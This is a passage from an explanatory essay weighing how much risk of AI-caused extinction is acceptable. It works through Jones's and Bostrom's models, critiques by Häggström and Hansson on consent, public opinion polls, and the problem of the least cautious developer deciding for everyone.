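The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. How long people should use AI then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a coefficient of risk aversion:

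- **Coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility):** Every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If *c* is measured in multiples of today's consumption, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, so it reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4 and people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^−0.4, or 33%.
- **Coefficient of 2:** A year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.
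- **Coefficient of 3:** People should stop after two and a half years, when they are 27% richer and have run a 2% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is only 5, below the current value of 6, and people should stop at once in all three cases. AI with 10% growth is worth using at all only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. The answer under logarithmic utility is extremely sensitive to this risk, which nobody knows, and Jones calls his own two figures for it "completely made up".

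### Why wealth buys less than longer life

The coefficient matters so much because any value above 1 limits how good a year of life can be. With a coefficient of 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so an AI that immediately brought infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which is a form of fanaticism. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually work with coefficients of relative risk aversion above 1.

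His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and compares adoption with ordinary growth of 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 10% and does nothing else, the highest risk worth taking is 35% with a coefficient barely above 1, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2, and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. If AI instead brought infinite wealth immediately, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. These are lower than the one in seven above because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same improvement.

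Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and he discounts future years at a net rate of 1%. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, with it. Since three-quarters of 67 is 50, the medical progress alone would justify a 25% risk. With 10% growth as well, the cut-off is 29% for a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

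The ceiling does not limit the value of extra years, because each year can be as good as the last. A 10% risk of extinction would therefore be far too high if AI only made people richer, but acceptable if it also doubled their lifespans.

These cut-offs assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

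### Paying to lower the risk

A society willing to accept a 4% risk of extinction should still lower it to 2% if it can do so cheaply. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in reduced economic activity to respond to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

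How much to spend on reducing extinction risk depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with such poor returns, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best choice is 8.3%. Jones also ran simulations with initial risks between 0 and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP.

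These figures give no weight to future generations. They rely on guesses about how effective safety spending is, and if the risk is low and spending hardly reduces it, the best amount to spend can be zero. But in most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified.

### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) accepts the largest risks. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison Hunt and Yampolskiy had made. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

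He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it any worse. An impersonal view also counts the people who would exist only if humanity survives.

The average person has about 40 years left. If AI let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, life expectancy would be 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once would then raise life expectancy if

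(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and *x* would have to be below 33%. If life also became twice as good, this second cut-off would rise to 67%.

Replying to a critic, Bostrom explained that the calculation behind the 97% figure shows only when launching would increase life expectancy, and that it leaves out who gains and who loses. He does not offer 97% as an acceptable risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

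If AI were certain to kill a random 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise slightly. Hardly anyone would approve, which shows the limits of the calculation. Bostrom answers that allowing a technology to develop may differ morally from killing people by lottery, even if the totals are the same. That may be so, but the lottery would leave survivors to carry on, so anyone who cares at all about humanity's future has a reason to think extinction is worse.

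### What moves the acceptable risk

The table collects cut-offs from both authors. The one for a 3% discount rate comes from applying that rate to Bostrom's formula.

| What success brings | Main assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite wealth, no longer lives (Jones) | Coefficient of 3, almost no discounting | 0.9% |
| 10% growth, no longer lives (Jones) | Coefficient of 3 | 1.9% |
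| 10% growth, no longer lives (Jones) | Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate (Jones) | Coefficient of 2 | 29% |
| 60 years of remaining life instead of 40 (Bostrom) | No discounting | 33% |
| 10% growth, no longer lives (Jones) | Coefficient of 1.01 | 35% |
| 1,400 years of remaining life instead of 40 (Bostrom) | 3% yearly discount | 44% |
| Infinite wealth, half the death rate (Jones) | Coefficient of 3, almost no discounting | 91% |
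| Infinite wealth, no longer lives (Jones) | Coefficient of 1.01 | 93% |
| 1,400 years of remaining life instead of 40 (Bostrom) | No discounting | 97% |

Whether AI would lengthen lives matters most. It accounts for the whole difference between 0.9% and 91%, since those two rows are otherwise the same. For people who expect AI to bring only wealth, the acceptable risk depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life.

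Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cut-off. Discounting reduces Bostrom's figure from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far off. In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the cut-off when AI brings only wealth, since extinction then counts as a greater loss, but raises it when AI lengthens lives, because later generations live longer too.

The 91% figure is especially suspect because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. A lower death rate therefore makes the population grow faster for ever, and with almost no discounting, those extra people account for most of the sum. He does not think this affects his main point, and gives another example in which the number of births each year is constant and future years are not discounted. In that example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is far below 91% but still enormous.

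### When to launch

The cut-offs in the table all come from comparing building AI with never building it. Another option is to delay AI until it is safer, as a heart patient can wait for a better surgeon at the risk of dying first. Bostrom models this choice with the same trade-off as Binder, except that the danger of waiting is that each person will die, rather than that humanity will go extinct.

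He assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before AI, which gives 40 years of remaining life. Suppose AI's risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Another year of research then removes two percentage points of risk. Waiting gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying first, but this costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has an 80% probability. The cost is therefore also two percentage points, and it is almost time to launch. More precisely, the best moment is when the risk has fallen to

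*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The table shows how long to wait for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in AI's risk | Launch once the risk is below | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
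| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile if research reduces the risk quickly, but the wait is then short. If research is very slow, there is little reason to wait. A permanent ban is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and research can't reduce it. A 3% discount rate lowers that threshold to 44%, so someone who thinks alignment is unlikely and that research can't make it more likely could favour a ban even under Bostrom's assumptions.

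In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In one version, it cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, then slows to 5% and eventually 2%. The early months of a pause reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths caused by the delay, but the later years usually do not. From a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts about 16 months, until the fast research ends. It can even be best to speed up development so that this research starts sooner, and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

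The burst of rapid research is an assumption, however, and nobody has evidence of how large it would be. Bostrom also considers tests from which developers can learn something about how dangerous their system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

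A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including that work might move to secret or military programmes, better hardware might cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He sees fewer dangers in a pause by a leading company, because it would end when rivals catch up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

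The model assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which weakens its advice on short delays. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The real rate is about 0.8%, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, if research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, launching becomes best at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Even someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has a good reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's table suggests, though not for ever.

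### People who don't exist yet

Much of the criticism of Bostrom concerns future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it strange that a philosopher known for stressing the quadrillions of people who might live in the far future now leaves them out. Bostrom openly acknowledges this and leaves the impersonal analysis for possible later work. Häggström replies that a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and he dreads policymakers taking Bostrom's paper literally.

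The result changes if people care even slightly about later generations. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter reprogrammed the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk and research that reduces it by a tenth each year, the optimal delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy is still about 1,000 years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the optimal delay is at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

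Another commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The arithmetic supports this, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years of life, more than a certain 40.

Defenders of the person-affecting view answer that most people act as if they held it. People are having fewer children, and in one survey most respondents did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. In the same discussion, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the view is correct, but that it may be one part of a better one. This is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it also means that the short delays in his tables show only what one part of morality favours.

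### What people want for themselves

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is right about what living people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to respond with abuse rather than accept even a 1% chance. People may care more about their children's future, or about humanity continuing, than about extra centuries for themselves. In polls, most Americans say they would wait for AI that is demonstrably safe.

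Bostrom partly allows for such caution by including a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once, but the adjustment is too small to reflect that reluctance. At his usual setting and without discounting, a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and a 93% chance of death to extend them from 40 to 1,400.

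Häggström calls it paternalism to say that people who refuse such gambles misunderstand their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to risking everyone's life to give people something they never asked for. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate matter from whether the gamble is a good one.

Some failures might also be worse than death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried about an AI that obeys a few powerful people and lets them dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formulas treat every failure as a quick death, so any real chance of this outcome makes the acceptable risk lower than they imply.

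### The same medicine by a safer route

The harm done by delaying superintelligence depends on what else could save the people who would die during the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares would delay it for a very long time, but apparently not forever, and they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help humanity build it safely. In the meantime, Yudkowsky's alternatives, such as new medicines and brain preservation, might save many of those people.

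Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer pause in AI development. If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause from a 50% starting risk would rise from 16 months to more than six years, or to about 15 years for people who discount the future less. Even before such treatments existed, people who became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years might sensibly postpone AI for 50 years.

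He doubts this will happen soon, since new medicines need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said today's methods of preserving brains have a reasonable chance of already being good enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. A government that wanted both a long delay and fewer deaths could therefore start by funding research on ageing, which would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived.

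### Old and young

A delay that is best on average won't be best for everyone. Under Bostrom's formula, if research reduces AI's risk by a tenth each year, an old person with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk is below 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that AI is supposed to bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she is older and the risk is lower. An early launch therefore mostly helps old people, though young people would lose the most years of life if it failed.

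Poor people, like old people, have more reason to accept the risk. In Jones's models, people who consume little gain more from growth, while the rich have more to lose. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the interests of the old, the sick and the poor count for more, and the best launch date is earlier.

That conclusion would change if a life of about 70 years were complete and further years added little. The old would then have almost nothing to gain from longer life, while the young could lose the full life still ahead of them, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

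## Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

A surgeon who correctly judges that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent before performing it. Whether a risk is worth taking is a separate question from who may take it on other people's behalf. Jones's and Bostrom's cut-offs concern only the first question.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. Or she can let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because sending him could be unfair to him and violate his rights.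 If the repairman volunteered, most of that objection would disappear, though the expected deaths would be the same.

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Hansson thinks it matters morally whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to make a fortune. The heads of AI companies risk both their own lives and other people's, but they stand to make far more money than most of the people they endanger.

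### A veto for everyone

In medicine, informed consent lets one non-expert veto some treatments, even against the will of many experts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. That works because the treatment mostly affects that person. If everyone could veto every risk others impose on them, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

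Giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large project, but any weaker rule would expose some people to risks they never agreed to. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Medical consent is also a yes or no to a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, whereas the public might want a different proposal, such as slower development or narrower AI tools.

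The argument against building advanced AI avoids the stalemate by forbidding only chances of extinction that are more than negligible. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson cites, argued that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights has no obvious way to decide which chances of death are too small to count. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm needn't be treated like a slight harm, but he knows of no way to derive such a limit from rights. The limit has to come from somewhere else, such as the everyday risks that HSE used for comparison.

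Hansson objects to justifying a risk by saying that reasonable people would agree to it if asked, because reasonable people follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty. In the earlier example of building AI now, later or never, three respectable rules led to three different choices.

His own proposal is that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that a fair system of risk-taking can override this right if the system benefits each person at risk. Driving fits this well, because most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from roads. AI is a poor fit because a handful of companies impose the risk, while nearly everyone else is only exposed to it. If AI cured most diseases, each person might still be better off on balance, but a healthy 20-year-old would gain much less from faster development than an old person would.

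### Consent by ballot

Häggström also concludes that medical consent doesn't suit projects that affect everyone, but he doesn't think this frees companies to go ahead. He wants "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who know the subject well. In August 2025 he wrote that neither existed. He adds that the case for asking people doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, because even successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

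One objection is that no electorate represents the world. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote would leave 96% of the people at risk without a say. Children and future generations can't vote anywhere, and people on the losing side of a vote would run the same risk as the winners. Elections therefore can't provide consent in the medical sense. Democracies settle other shared risks through decisions that people had a fair chance to influence and can later reverse. Elections can give people that influence here too, but no later vote could reverse extinction.

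Another objection is that nobody held a vote on the steam engine, electricity or the internet, and that requiring one might have deprived humanity of great benefits. But hardly anyone thought those inventions might kill everybody, and governments could regulate them as the harms appeared. Voters have also occasionally decided on the use of a hazardous technology. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a finished nuclear power station.

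Using a company's AI products is weak evidence of consent to the risk of extinction, though a company might argue otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed to very little, and people who never use AI face the same risk as those who use it every day.

### What people say they would accept

Opinion polls can't give consent, but they are the best evidence of what people might consent to. For the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), researchers put some of these trade-offs to 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the main results:

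- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Häggström guessed that the average person would respond abusively to an offer carrying a 1% risk, and he seems to have been about half right. Under Bostrom's formula, by contrast, a risk of up to 33% is acceptable for 20 extra years.

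Support for a ten-year delay is harder to interpret. At the world's present death rate, nearly 8% of people would die in those ten years, while the delay would reduce the risk by only 4.5 percentage points. Someone who expected AI to cure ageing, and cared only about people now alive, should therefore reject the delay. The respondents may not have expected such cures, or may have cared about more than their own survival.

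Noetel's headline comparison is less useful than these answers. He gives each traveller's risk of dying on a commercial flight as one in 30 million, and the total as about 150 deaths a year. He says expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier. Their lowest estimate is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and dividing that by one in 30 million gives a ratio of 600,000. The figure of 4,000 instead matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, or 4,000 times 150. So he seems to be comparing average deaths per year, although the aviation figure beside the comparison is a risk per flight.

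The ratio depends greatly on the unit chosen. If the 2% were a risk of extinction spread evenly over 75 years, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 3,750. That is 8,000 times the risk of taking one flight a year, but only 800 times the risk of taking ten. If the forecasters are right, AI looks far more dangerous than flying in any of these units. But the 94% were endorsing the safety of aviation in general, and probably few of them had a particular number in mind.

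People also find small probabilities hard to judge. In a discussion of the survey's 2024 edition, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a member of the team doubted that most people, himself included, are good at calibrating probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. Nearly every proposed limit on AI risk falls in or below that range. About a third of the 2024 respondents thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 50 years. When Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, asked in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of extinction in the next two decades, 75% said no, though someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly answer either way.

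SARA's question about delay partly avoids this problem by stating the probabilities. But people may have responded to the tenfold reduction in risk rather than to its absolute size. Researchers could check by offering another group the same delay for a cut from 0.05% to 0.005%. If 80% still agreed, researchers could infer little from the answers about how much risk people will tolerate.

### How the question changes the answer

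American polls show how much depends on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's own survey of 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in online panel. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe:

| Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
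| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% to 21% for standards |

Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21%, depending on what other options respondents had. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to what the ban would do, but the question offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements.

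The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published an earlier poll of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The poll found that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions. They include the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and others who would allow it once someone confirms that it is safe and controllable, so the two groups would disagree once that happened. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third must have supported both.

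In the same poll, two-thirds of respondents said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of that 23% may have meant it, but "a bad reason not to develop" is easy to misread.

Both sponsors want stricter rules for AI, but a sponsor's views don't always predict its results. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% of Australians said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. That is lower than the figures from the Lowy Institute, an independent think tank, which were 64% in March and 65% in November, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Xinhua also reports a Pew Research Center survey of more than 30 countries, in which Australians were among the most likely to say they were more concerned than excited about the growing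 use of AI. Australian answers, including those in SARA, may therefore be more cautious than the world's.

These polls are evidence that companies lack the public's consent to carry on as they choose. In the Bryson Gillette poll, only 16% were willing to let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, people put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ahead of the companies building it. A government can't tell from these polls whether the public would accept a 0.1% risk or a 1% risk, or whether it would prefer a ban to strict standards.

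### The least cautious developer

At present, each company decides for itself whether to take the risk. Suppose a company's owners and staff number 80,000, or one in every 100,000 people alive. They would suffer one in 100,000 of the deaths if its model caused extinction, but would keep a large part of the profit if it succeeded. A company that waits also gives up the profit without escaping the danger, because a rival may release a similar model.

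In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Stuart Russell says the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He says governments that allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". Nobody can verify what executives privately want, but Anthropic's policy fits Russell's description, because it promises to delay a dangerous model only if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are equally careful.

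This can go wrong even if no firm is greedy. Suppose five firms care only about humanity's good, and all refuse to release a model with more than a 2% chance of causing extinction. They examine the same new kind of model and estimate its risk at 1%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 30%. The average estimate is nearly 12%, and four of the five would hold the model back, but the firm that estimated 1% releases it and everyone runs the risk. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

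The other firms may then decide that the danger exists whatever they do, and release their own versions. If each version has a separate 4% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%, even though none of the five firms would have accepted more than 2%.

Having more firms also increases the chance of a mistake. Suppose each firm independently has a 20% chance of misjudging which side of the limit a model is on. The table shows how often five such firms would get it wrong under different rules.

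| Who decides | A dangerous model goes ahead | A safe model is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any firm may release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| One firm decides for all | 20% | 20% |
| A majority of the five decides | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

If any one judge can decide to go ahead, the least cautious judge decides for everyone. Giving every judge a veto leaves the decision to the most cautious one, which is Hansson's stalemate again. Majority rule leads to far fewer mistakes overall than either of these rules, though someone who considers extinction much worse than a needless delay might still prefer to require four of the five judges to agree to go ahead.

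Real firms' mistakes are not independent, because their researchers read the same papers and use similar tests. If all five firms always erred together, every voting rule would fail 20% of the time. A vote among companies would also not correct for their shared interest in going ahead, so outsiders would have to vote too.

### Attempts to decide together

The statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 tried to take the decision away from individual companies. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* makes lifting the ban conditional on both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore refuse the risk even if every scientist were satisfied, as the 30% who said "never" presumably would.

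The signatories otherwise disagree widely. They include Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement doesn't specify whose public must agree, how large a majority would count as strong, or who would measure it. Strong support in the United States combined with strong opposition in India would meet its condition under some readings but not others.

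In November 2026, a lawsuit in San Francisco took the dispute to court. Unlike a petition, a court ruling can bind the companies in the case. But judges have to apply existing law, which wasn't written to settle how much extinction risk is acceptable, and an American ruling would not stop developers in China.

The UN Secretary-General has also called for a collective response. The UN comes closer than any other body to representing everyone at risk, though it does so through their governments, some of them unelected. The General Assembly can't force its members to limit AI. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, each have a veto.
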